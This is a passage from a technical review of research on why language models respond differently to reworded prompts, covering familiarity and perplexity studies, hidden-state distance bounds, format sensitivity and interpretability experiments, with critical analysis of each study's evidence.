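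Across all the relations, concept vectors were more consistent between formats than function vectors, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format. Concept vectors also had very little effect in prompts with no examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a task already present in the prompt, whereas function vectors can start one. They leave open whether the concept heads detect the task for the function heads to carry out, or act as a backup that rarely affects the answer.

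There is strong evidence that function vectors depend on format, but it doesn't show that each format has its own mechanism. Opiełka and colleagues also patched heads' average outputs from one format into damaged prompts in another. The heads with the largest effects were still mostly the original function-vector heads, and none were top concept heads. When outputs from multiple-choice prompts were patched into open-ended English ones, the best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 2. So the same heads can drive performance in several formats, even though their outputs in those formats point in very different directions. All three formats used examples, so the study doesn't test whether instructions work differently.

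### How prompts rearrange the hidden states

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, compared instructions and examples without selecting heads at all. They asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to label sentences as joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. The instruction listed these five categories, while the example-based prompts contained between 1 and 40 labelled sentences. For each layer, they measured how easily a simple classifier could tell the categories apart from the hidden states. Their measure, manifold capacity, is

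*α* = *P* / *D*\*

where *P* is the number of categories and *D*\* is roughly the number of dimensions needed to separate one category from the rest with a flat boundary. If five categories need 50 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1. If they need only 25, it is 0.2, and the categories are easier to separate.

Examples made the sentiments more separable in the states of the test sentence, from the early and middle layers onwards. The instruction had little effect there and worked mainly at the last token, where the model prepares its answer. Much of this apparent difference in mechanism may have nothing to do with representing the task, because simply reading similar sentences seems to produce a good part of the examples' effect. Swapping the labels, so that joyful sentences carried the label "Anger", hardly changed the states of the test sentence. Examples of a different task, such as labelling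 the topic, also made the sentiments more separable, though by less.

Instructions may also change how a model represents the text that follows them more than this experiment suggests. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports that in three language models and three models that also process images, prompts reshaped the model's states for the content after the prompt towards the structure of the requested task. Shifting every state by the same amount reproduced some of the change in behaviour. Nearly recovering the new arrangement of states required an affine transformation, which can also stretch the space and mix its dimensions. Adding a function vector is only a shift, so it may capture only part of what a prompt does.

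Kirsanov and colleagues also studied why some sets of examples fail. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the sentences chosen, yet separability at the last token barely changed. Even the worst sets left the sentiments more separable than the instruction did. The researchers conclude that the model's representations contained the sentiment information, but its final step, the unembedding, did not turn it into the right label.

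Two things could complicate that diagnosis. First, an answer counted as correct only if the first token of the exact label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model that preferred "Happy" to "Joy" would have failed because of the scoring. Second, separable sentiments show that the model can distinguish a joyful sentence from a sad one, but not that it has represented the task as naming the emotion. A weak task signal could make the model produce the wrong word while leaving the sentiments just as separable.

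## The view that models do better with familiar wording

Models may also be sensitive to prompt wording because of the text they were trained on. A model gets far more practice at predicting common phrases than rare ones, so a prompt might work better the more its wording resembles the training text. Two prompts with the same meaning could then give different results because one is more familiar. Razavi and colleagues suggested an explanation of this kind.

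Researchers can test this idea without looking inside the model. They can rank many wordings of the same task by familiarity and check whether the model is more accurate with the more familiar ones. The results so far are mixed.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

It is hard to count how often a prompt appears in training data, even when the data are available. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training text of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, for 108 prompts that all posed the same task. They found exact matches for only 9. They therefore used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *N* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

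perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities, taking the *N*th root and inverting the result gives the same number.

Suppose a model reads "What is the opposite", treats each word as one token, and gives the four words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If "antithesis" replaces "opposite" and has a probability of 1/128, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8.

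Rare words don't always raise perplexity this much. If the model splits "antithesis" into two tokens and the second is certain once the first has appeared, the same product covers five tokens, and the perplexity is only about 5.3. In one of Gonen and colleagues' antonym prompts, the version with "antithesis" had a slightly lower perplexity (10.85) than the one with "opposite" (11.15). Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the whole sequence, not how common its words are.

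### The original correlations

To get many wordings of each task, Gonen and colleagues started with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and then translated the results into other languages and back into English. This gave them 94 to 178 prompts per task. When sorting news articles by topic, OPT-175B was 41% accurate with the prompt "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% accurate with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

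Gonen and colleagues tested three sizes of OPT and Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on single-word translation, antonyms, and seven classification tasks. For each prompt, they filled in 1,000 inputs and averaged the perplexity of the full text, leaving out the answer. In the classification tasks, they also listed the possible labels in the prompt and used log-likelihood scoring.

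If familiar prompts work better, perplexity and accuracy should be negatively correlated. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between them for the two largest models. It also shows how many points of accuracy the three prompts with the lowest perplexity gained over the handwritten ones:

| Task | OPT-175B: correlation | OPT-175B: gain | Bloom: correlation | Bloom: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
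| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | +10.2 | −0.51 | +10.0 |
| General topics (DBpedia) | −0.42 | −5.7 | −0.21 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −1.1 | −0.55 | +3.6 |
| Correct grammar (CoLA) | −0.02 | +3.1 | −0.26 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.20 | +1.4 | −0.14 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −2.3 | −0.03 | +7.8 |

Across all four models, 22 of the 28 correlations were negative, 14 of them significantly. Four were significantly positive, three of those on film reviews. Choosing low-perplexity prompts raised scores by an average of only 1.8 points for OPT-175B and 2.3 for Bloom. Bloom lost 12.5 points on AG News, so the few most familiar prompts can do badly even when the trend over a hundred prompts is clear.

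The two models also shared, on average, 7.1 of their 10 most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity) but only 3.1 of their 10 most accurate ones. Accuracy must therefore depend heavily on something that differs between the models and that perplexity doesn't capture.

The most consistent results came from word translation, where the correlation for OPT-175B was between −0.57 and −0.62 in all nine languages. The prompts differed only in the name of the language, so these nine results are not independent. Much of the effect came from quotation marks. Prompts such as 'The word for "dog" in French is "' had lower perplexity and better scores than versions without the marks. Among prompts with quotation marks, the correlation weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

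Quotation marks could improve the score by marking where the answer goes, which has little to do with familiarity. The score in this task was the probability that the correct word came immediately next. After a bare "is", the model may continue with "a" or "the", but after an open quotation mark, little other than the answer could come next.

### Changing one feature at a time

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested the same idea with 550 handwritten prompts. They varied one feature at a time, such as the tense, the verb form or a single noun. For example, they replaced "review" in "Do you find this movie review positive?" with "appraisal", "commentary", "critique" or "evaluation". The six datasets covered sentiment, question answering, and inference from one sentence to another. The five models were LLaMA-30B and two sizes each of OPT and OPT-IML,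 a version of OPT further trained on instructions.

They found no general advantage for low-perplexity prompts. Of their 30 rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy, 15 were negative and 15 positive. Nine of the positive ones were significant, compared with six of the negative ones.

Both groups tested OPT-30B on the IMDB film reviews, but they used different prompts. Gonen and colleagues found a correlation of +0.22, and Leidinger and colleagues found one of −0.37, so each group's result on this dataset went against its own general conclusion. Whether low perplexity seems to help can evidently depend on which wordings researchers include.

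The narrower range of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Leidinger and colleagues used short sentences with similar structures, and correlations are harder to detect when perplexity varies little. But a narrow range would push the correlations towards zero, so it can't explain why so many were significantly positive.

Some of their prompts also change the meaning of the question. "Must you find this movie review positive?" doesn't mean the same as "Do you find this movie review positive?" Yet "must" was the best of seven modal verbs for OPT-30B on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with an average accuracy of 83%. "Might" was the worst, at 66%. Both questions sound odd, so familiarity doesn't obviously explain the 17-point gap.

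Word frequency predicted accuracy no better than perplexity did. Leidinger and colleagues counted how often each synonym appeared in a web corpus of 14 billion words. On the question-answering datasets, the correlations were close to zero. On the sentiment datasets, OPT-IML-30B did better with rarer words, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.47. Prompt length and the number of dictionary senses of each synonym had no consistent effect either. (For the inference datasets, the paper gives identical figures for frequency and number of senses, probably through a copying error, so those are best ignored.)

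OPT-IML also allows a more direct test of exposure, because its instruction data are known. Most of its training instructions for film reviews contained the word "review", but on IMDB the 30B model scored 89% with "review" and 93% with either "appraisal" or "commentary". Ordinary OPT-30B gave the opposite result on SST-2, scoring 81% with "review" and 64% with "commentary".

### Prompts with misleading instructions or none

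If models responded mainly to how familiar the wording was, the meaning of an instruction might matter less than one would expect. Webson and Pavlick reported evidence of this in 2022. As Leidinger and colleagues describe it, models given worked examples along with an instruction did reasonably well on inference tasks even when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading.

The result fits the familiarity account because a misleading instruction can still be fluent. A simpler explanation is that the model inferred the task from the examples, so the result is weak evidence about instructions given without examples.

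When Leidinger and colleagues tested models without any instruction or examples, the effect of omitting the instruction depended on the rest of the prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OPT-IML-30B scored 72% with no instruction, better than its average for any group of instructions. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it scored 37% without an instruction and about 92% with one. A BoolQ input already contains a question, but an SST-2 input doesn't indicate what the task is.

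### Adding the difficulty of the task

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FAMICOM*, argued that familiarity predicts performance only among tasks of similar difficulty. A model may find the wording of a question entirely familiar and still fail because the answer takes several steps. One of their examples asks which film is most like *The Lion King*, *Monsters, Inc.*, *Catch Me If You Can* and *Minority Report*. The model has to work out what the films have in common before it can compare the options. Their measure combines the two factors:

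FamiCom = *f*^*a* × *c*^(−*b*)

Here *f* is familiarity and *c* is complexity, which they estimated by asking the model how many steps the problem takes. The best values of *a* and *b* were both 1, so the measure is familiarity divided by complexity. A prompt with a familiarity of 0.6 scores 0.2 if the problem takes three steps and 0.3 if it takes two.

Li and colleagues tested how well familiarity and complexity track accuracy on 28 multiple-choice tasks, giving the model three worked examples from other tasks before each question. They measured familiarity by the similarity among the vectors of the 20 least expected tokens in each prompt, not by perplexity. For Mistral-7B, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.43 for familiarity alone, 0.70 for complexity alone and 0.85 for the two combined.

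These correlations are less impressive than they look. The p-value for familiarity is 0.002, and it would be far smaller if the correlation were calculated over the roughly 100,000 separate pairings of questions and examples. So the figures presumably compare averages over groups of prompts, and averaging removes noise and raises correlations. The study also compares different questions, and models do worse on harder ones, as expected. Two wordings of the same question should need about the same number of steps, so complexity can't explain much of the difference in performance between them.

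In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues did compare wordings, choosing among an expert's description and four rewritten versions for each of five classification tasks. Choosing by perplexity beat the expert's description by an average of 3.3 points, and choosing by FamiCom beat it by 4.6. Adding complexity to the measure therefore improved the average by just 1.3 points, and it led to a worse choice on the grammar task.

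### Choosing the more common of two paraphrases

The strongest recent evidence for the familiarity account comes from Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*. They propose that, of two paraphrases with the same meaning, the one with more common words should work better. Their measure of a sentence's frequency is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its *K* words:

sentence frequency = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(1/*K*)

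Word frequencies come from public sources, so the measure doesn't require access to the training data. It ignores word order, so "push of antonym the" is as frequent as "the antonym of push", although the first would have a much higher perplexity. An appendix to the paper sets out the relation between the two measures, which amounts to

ln(perplexity) = −ln(sentence frequency) + average model error + average effect of context

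If a model ignored context and predicted every word at its true overall rate, both extra terms would be zero and perplexity would equal 1 divided by the sentence frequency. Lu and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which the more frequent of two paraphrases is also the more predictable. The proof covers only how well the model predicts the prompt, so experiments are needed to test whether the model also gives better answers.

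To build matched pairs, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each sentence twenty times, ten times with "less common, more complex words" and ten times with "more common, simpler words". They took the versions with the lowest and highest frequency, and kept the pair only if three annotators all judged that both had the same meaning as the original. Of the 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, 738 survived. The accuracies were:

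| Task | Pairs | GPT-4o-mini, rare → common | DeepSeek-V3, rare → common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 738 | 60.7% → 68.7% | 63.6% → 71.5% |
| Common-sense questions | 575 | 67.5% → 69.7% | 70.4% → 72.4% |
| Choosing a software tool | 114 | 60.5% → 66.7% | 61.4% → 64.0% |

The gain in mathematics persisted in larger models. Across seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, it was between 4 and 9 points, and the 72-billion-parameter model gained nearly 8. The other gains are less certain. A gain of 2 points on 575 questions is only about a dozen more correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3's gain in choosing tools comes from three questions.

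The mathematics result is puzzlingly one-sided and needs replication. Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved the rare-word version of a problem, it also solved the common-word version. For DeepSeek-V3, that means common wording changed about 59 problems from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. In Hua and colleagues' hand-marked answers, by contrast, rewording changed the results on individual questions in both directions.

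They also tested translation from English into 100 languages. DeepSeek-V3 did better with common words in 99 of them, as measured by BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. But the reference translates the original sentence, and the paraphrases sometimes differ from it in meaning. In one example, the original mentions "severe child abuse or trauma", and the version with rare words has "intense child exploitation or mental harm". In another, "cinematic production" replaces "movie". The Serbian output translates this faithfully as "film production", which lowers its score because the reference has just "film".

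### Specialised terms and explicit directions

A much larger study provides evidence against preferring common words. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, started with 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini-2.5-flash wrote ten variants of each, bringing the total to 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100.

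Only one of the five strategies used to create the variants was plain paraphrase. The others added irrelevant background, changed the tone, introduced vague terms such as "roughly", or inserted typos. Vague terms can change the task itself, so some of the measured variation is not prompt sensitivity in the strict sense.

For each group of eleven prompts, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean score and the standard deviation, and fitted a line:

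mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line predicts a mean of 88 for a group with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 72 for a group with a standard deviation of 20. It accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and suggest that quality and stability have shared linguistic causes.

Much of the relation between mean score and standard deviation could be arithmetic. Suppose all eleven prompts in a group score 90. If one of them fails and scores 35, the mean drops to 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16. With two such failures, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 21. Occasional failures in otherwise good groups will therefore produce a negative relation between the two, whatever caused the failures. The comparison is also between groups, each with its own task, so it can't show that one wording of a task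 is better than another.

Xie and colleagues looked for those linguistic causes by searching the instructions with above-average quality and stability for words and short phrases that were unusually common in them. These included specialised terms, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They argue that such phrases leave the model fewer ways to interpret the request.

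One of their examples replaces "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". Lu and colleagues' rule would favour the first version because its words are more common. A defender of the familiarity account could reply that "function parameters" is a familiar phrase in writing about programming, which is the text that matters for a programming task. If so, overall word frequency is the wrong measure, and the right one depends on the subject.

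The second version also contains more information, since "inputs" could mean many things. Xie and colleagues tested their advice with a program that rewrites prompts to use specialised terms and explicit directions. They report that variation in performance on code generation fell by 40.7%. The rewriting can add requirements that the user never stated, such as a format for the answer, so the result is better evidence that being specific helps than that wording matters when the meaning stays the same.

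### Separating familiarity from clarity and memory

All these studies face the problem that people tend to write clearly when they use common phrases. A familiar prompt may therefore work well only because it is clear. Lu and colleagues built this problem into their data by asking GPT-4o-mini for "simpler" words in one set and "more complex" words in the other. On a standard readability scale, the mathematics problems with common words were at US school grade 4.4, and those with rare words were at grade 6.4.

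They reply that frequency and readability were only weakly correlated across their sentences. They also found that common words kept their advantage in 144 translation pairs whose sentences had equally deep grammatical structures. This makes complicated grammar an unlikely explanation, at least for translation. It doesn't rule out that the rare words were less precise or slightly wrong for the context, as "exploitation" was when it replaced "abuse".

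Common words can also be too general. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the pair "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are roughly equivalent in many conversations but not in all. "Dog" is more common but less informative. Always choosing the more common word would sometimes help the model, but it would sometimes remove a detail that the answer depends on.

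A model may also do better with a benchmark question's original wording because the question appeared in its training data next to the answer. It may then answer the original from memory but fail on a reworded version that it would have to work out. This effect is narrower than familiarity with common phrases. Memory should favour the original wording over every paraphrase, whereas a more common paraphrase could work better than the original if the cause is general familiarity.

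In Lu and colleagues' two printed translation examples, the version with common words had a higher BLEU score than the original (0.62 against 0.52, and 0.64 against 0.50), but these are hand-picked cases. Their mathematics result compares two rewritten versions, so neither had the full benefit of memorised wording, although the simpler version may often have stayed closer to the original. Testing models on questions written after their training ended would remove any advantage from memorised wording.

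Even a reliable correlation wouldn't explain how familiar wording improves an answer. Gonen and colleagues offer the intuition that an expected sequence helps the model extract the relevant information, but they don't test what happens inside the model. Unfamiliar wording might weaken the signal from the attention heads whose output names the task, or put the model into an unusual hidden state.

Controlling a model's training text would show whether exposure is the cause. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in which of two equivalent phrasings is common. If each copy did better with the phrasing it had seen more often, clarity could not explain the difference, because both copies would receive the same prompts. In a similar experiment, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on paraphrases with common words and on paraphrases with rare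 words, then compared the resulting models on the original benchmark sentences. Testing each model on both kinds of paraphrase would show whether training on rare wording removes its disadvantage.

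## The view that wording persists in the model's internal states

A model's layers may never fully separate a prompt's meaning from its form. Traces of the exact words, spacing and grammar would then survive to the last layer and affect the answer. If the layers instead kept only what two paraphrases have in common, both would lead to the same answer. When traces of wording do survive, two phrasings could leave the model in different states even if they were equally common.

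Liu and Chu put this view in mathematical form in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They derive a limit on how much an answer's probability can change between two prompts. The limit grows with the distance between the prompts' hidden states.

### From distance to probability

Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts after the same layer, and let *y* be the correct answer. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the model as a function that turns a hidden state into the log-probability of *y*. Their measure of sensitivity is the change

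Δ = log P(*y* | *h*₁) − log P(*y* | *h*₀)

The derivation starts with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a known point by a straight line. A hidden state has many dimensions, so the line has a slope in each of them. The list of these slopes at *h*₀ is the gradient, *g*, and

Δ ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The approximation's error grows with the square of the distance between the states.

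Next comes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives the limit:

|Δ| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.02 and the states are 70 apart. The log-probability can then change by at most 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. Since e^1.4 is about 4, the answer could be up to about four times as probable under one prompt as under the other. If the states were 7 apart, the limit would be 0.14, and the answer could be at most about 1.15 times as probable.

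### How far apart the states are

Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance layer by layer in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into the 12 prompt templates that Zhuo and colleagues had used. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between states for the same ARC-Challenge question grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of gradient and distance still rose in every model.

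Liu and Chu argue that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart rather than clustering them. They contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier that they trained on small photographs in ten classes. In that model, images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages.

The distances for the image classifier and the language models aren't directly comparable. Liu and Chu rescaled every vector from the image classifier to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't rescale the language models' vectors, so those distances can grow simply because the hidden states get longer.

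Hidden states get longer because each layer adds its output to the running state. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the length after *L* layers would be about √*L*. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Two states of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 4.5 apart. If both grow to length 43 and the angle between them stays the same, they are about 19 apart.

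Longer states don't necessarily make the answer more sensitive, because in the standard design each layer rescales the state before processing it (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025). Doubling the length of both states would double the distance between them but roughly halve the gradient. This may be why the distance drops suddenly at certain layers in some Pythia and GPT-2 models just as the gradient jumps. Growing length can't easily explain why the product of distance and gradient rises, but it makes the figure of 70 hard to interpret.

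A better test of clustering would compare the angle between two wordings of one question with the angle between two different questions in the same wording. If the first angle were smaller, the model would be grouping prompts by meaning even while all the distances grew. Liu and Chu themselves cite a finding by Wu and Varshney (2025) that language models tend to cluster inputs from the same task.

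### Which edits move the states most

To compare kinds of rewording, Liu and Chu edited a single template in seven ways:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the first half | "helpful" becomes "useful" |
| Synonym in the second half | "correct answer" becomes "suitable answer" |
| Slight shift in token positions | Delete "correct" and add "below" |
| Large shift in token positions | Move the closing instruction to the start |
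| Typing errors | Omit a letter or hit a neighbouring key |
| Formatting slips | Add a space, a comma or a stray capital |
| Paraphrase | Have GPT-5.4 replace one to three words |

Moving the closing instruction to the start always changed the model's internal states more than a slight shift did. Typing errors usually had a larger effect than formatting slips, and paraphrases had the smallest. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens unchanged.

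Liu and Chu conclude in the main text that shifts move the states further than synonyms do, but they contradict this in an appendix, where they write that synonyms move them further in every case. The position of a synonym had no consistent effect. In the smaller Qwen1.5 models, the states moved further when the synonym was in the second half of the template, while in the largest they moved further when it was in the first half. The Pythia and GPT-2 models showed no such switch.

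All these rankings are based on distance, so they would rank prompt sensitivity only if a larger distance reliably meant a larger change in the answer.

### Why a high limit can go with a small change

Under the straight-line approximation, the size of the actual change is

|Δ| ≈ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖ × |cos *θ*|

where *θ* is the angle between the gradient and the difference between the two states. The limit assumes the worst case, in which the wording moves the state in exactly the direction that affects the answer most. If the cosine were 0.1, the change in the example above would be 0.14 instead of 1.4. A reworded prompt could move the state a long way in directions that hardly matter.

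Liu and Chu found a case of this themselves. When they made the token to predict a random digit instead of the correct option, the limit rose but the measured change in log-probability fell.

The linear approximation is also doubtful when the two prompts' internal states are far apart. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% under the first prompt, a fourfold increase would give it an impossible 200% under the second. Liu and Chu justify the approximation by assuming that prompts with the same meaning have nearby states, but their main finding is that the states move far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

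The rise of the limit across layers is less important than it seems. Two prompts produce a single change in the answer's log-probability, whichever layer's states go into the formula. If the limits from all layers were valid, that change could be no larger than the lowest of them, however high the limit rose at later layers.

There is some evidence that the limit tracks real sensitivity. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often a model's answers to a question differ between prompts. But each family has only two or three models, and Liu and Chu describe the correlation as strong without giving a coefficient.

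### Copying one prompt's state into another

An intervention provides more direct evidence. Liu and Chu ran a model on two prompts with the same meaning, overwrote the first prompt's hidden state with the second's at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. This sets the distance at that layer to zero. They then measured how far the answer's log-probability still was from its value in the normal run of the second prompt. These are the averages for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, with the equivalent ratios of probabilities:

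| Where they overwrote the state | Difference in log-probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference also shrank in the other ten models, and on all four datasets.

The remaining differences point to a gap in the theory. When the distance is zero, the formula's limit is also zero, but the log-probabilities still differed by 0.73 to 1.66. Liu and Chu probably overwrote the state only at the last token position, in which case attention in later layers could still bring in information from earlier positions, where the two prompts differed. The formula ignores those positions, so it is a true limit only after the last layer.

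The experiment also can't show that distance itself causes the sensitivity. Copying a hidden state copies everything in it, including the task signal and any answer the model has already computed, so the outputs would probably move closer together even if the two prompts asked different questions. A more specific test would remove only the part of the state that identifies the wording, then check whether the answers agree.

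Some of the original gap of 2.49 may come from the format of the reply, because five of the 12 templates end with the last option and don't indicate that a letter should come next.

This could also explain why Liu and Chu found that the template accounted for more of the variation in raw scores than the question did, in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. A template that makes every letter less likely would change the raw scores a great deal without changing which option scores highest.

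### Spaces and capital letters

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, compared distances between hidden states with changes in the model's answer. They varied three details of the prompt's labels: whether a space preceded a label such as "Question", whether the label was in capitals, and whether a space followed the colon. They counted a question as inconsistent unless all eight resulting formats led to the same answer.

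On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 10% of questions and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 7%. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised these figures to 25% and 8%. Each prompt detail caused about the same inconsistency on average, and the most disruptive one varied with the task, the model and the prompting style.

Three graduate students also answered a set of true-or-false questions in all eight formats. One was consistent on every question, and another was inconsistent on 1.3% of them. The third was inconsistent on 16% across the eight formats and on 24% when the same format was repeated eight times, so lapses of attention explain this student's inconsistency better than formatting does.

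Kang and colleagues reduced each final-layer state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to four numbers, and from these a simple classifier identified which of the eight formats the prompt used, with over 99% accuracy. The prompts asked for a structured reply with a label in the same style, such as "Answer" or "ANSWER", so the model needed to retain the format to reply correctly, and doing so isn't necessarily a flaw. The relative stability of concept vectors across formats suggests that models can also represent meaning somewhat independently of layout.

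The correlation between distance and consistency is more relevant. For each of the 28 pairs of eight formats, Kang and colleagues compared the distance between the model's internal states with how often it gave the same answer under both formats. In the layer with the strongest relation, usually a middle one, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was between −0.31 and −0.64, depending on the task and prompting style. The model tended to give the same answer less often when the states were further apart. Picking the strongest of 32 layers exaggerates the relation, and the correlation averaged over all layers was between −0.11 and −0.46.

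Kang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a change of format moves the hidden states, which in turn changes the answer. They support the first step with correlations of 0.64 to 0.92, in the best layers, between the number of formatting differences and the distance between hidden states. But they didn't intervene on the states, so a change of format could affect the distance and the answer separately.

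The model's confidence in its answer predicted consistency about as well as distance did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67 in 13 of 17 settings. A small shift in the hidden state might change a low-confidence answer, while a much larger shift might not change a high-confidence one. Distance alone would then be a poor predictor of whether the answer to a particular question changes.

### Training on several formats

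If a model mixes up form and meaning because it has rarely seen the same question in different layouts, training on several layouts should help. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on four datasets, with every training question in all eight formats. They then tested it on new questions in the same formats. These are some of the rates of inconsistency:

| Test | Prompt | Before | After |
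|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | No examples | 10% | 9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Four examples | 51% | 13% |
| QASC (science questions) | Four examples | 84% | 33% |
| True-or-false questions | Four examples | 24% | 34% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Reasoning, no examples | 75% | 52% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | Reasoning, four examples | 37% | 48% |

The biggest improvements came where the model had been unusually erratic. With four examples on QASC, the instruction-tuned model was inconsistent on 84% of questions, compared with only 10% for its base version. Adding the examples also cut the instruction-tuned model's accuracy from 82% to 61%. This combination of model and prompt evidently caused a problem, which fine-tuning may have fixed without making the model less sensitive to format in general.

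Kang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on CommonsenseQA questions it had been trained on, presented in 32 new formats, some with indentation or bullet points. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but inconsistency also rose slightly, from 18% to 21%. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model the answers without making it less sensitive to format.

Training may still be able to solve the problem. The training set for CommonsenseQA had only 244 questions, and training on eight combinations of spaces and capitals is unlikely to teach a model to ignore bullet points as well. Kang and colleagues also don't report whether fine-tuning brought the hidden states for different formats closer together, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

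### A direction linked to phrasing

The distance between two internal states counts every difference equally. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, instead found a specific direction in the models' representations of prompts that predicts whether the reply will obey a user's constraint, such as avoiding a certain word. Moving the representations along this direction made the models obey more often than random changes did.

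The direction aligned more closely with the changes caused by rephrasing a prompt than with the familiarity of the task or the difficulty of the instruction. Some phrasings may therefore put a model into a state in which it is more likely to comply.

The evidence for this is limited to 20 prompts, one type of instruction and two Llama-2 models. The direction didn't carry over from one type of instruction to another, so it isn't a general signal for following instructions. The result doesn't rule out weak task signals as the cause, because a better phrasing could improve compliance by strengthening those signals.

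### Changes of grammar

A sentence's structure can change while nearly all its words stay the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) rewrote 239 political statements in four ways meant to preserve the meaning, and also used negated and opposite versions. They asked four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families to rate their agreement with each version from 1 to 7, sampling 30 ratings per prompt.

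One statement was that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate upon entry. The table shows how each rewrite changed it, and the typical difference in ratings between wordings across all the statements, which is √(2 × variance between wordings):

| Rewrite | Example | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The certificate "should be able to be requested" | 1.1 | 0.4 |
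| It-cleft | "It is the vaccination certificate that" organisers should be able to request | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Wh-cleft | "What the organizers of events should be able to request is" a certificate | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Verb and noun | Organisers can "make a request for" a certificate | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The content of the statements mattered more than their grammar. Ratings of two different statements typically differed by 2.1 to 2.3 points for Gemma-3-4B and about 1 point for Qwen3-14B. Liu and Chu found that templates mattered more than questions, but they also varied the layout around the question and whether the prompt asked for a letter. Huang and colleagues kept the reply format fixed and considered only the relative probabilities of the seven digits, so a wording that made all digits less likely would have had no effect on their results.

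Some of the shifts may be reasonable responses to a change in meaning. For example, the wording "It is the vaccination certificate that" suggests that organisers should be able to request the certificate but not other things. Huang and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand but accept that small differences in meaning may remain.

To find where in the model the wording takes effect, they patched activity at the last token position from the run on the original statement into the run on the rewritten one. Their score is the share of the difference between the two sets of ratings that the patch removes:

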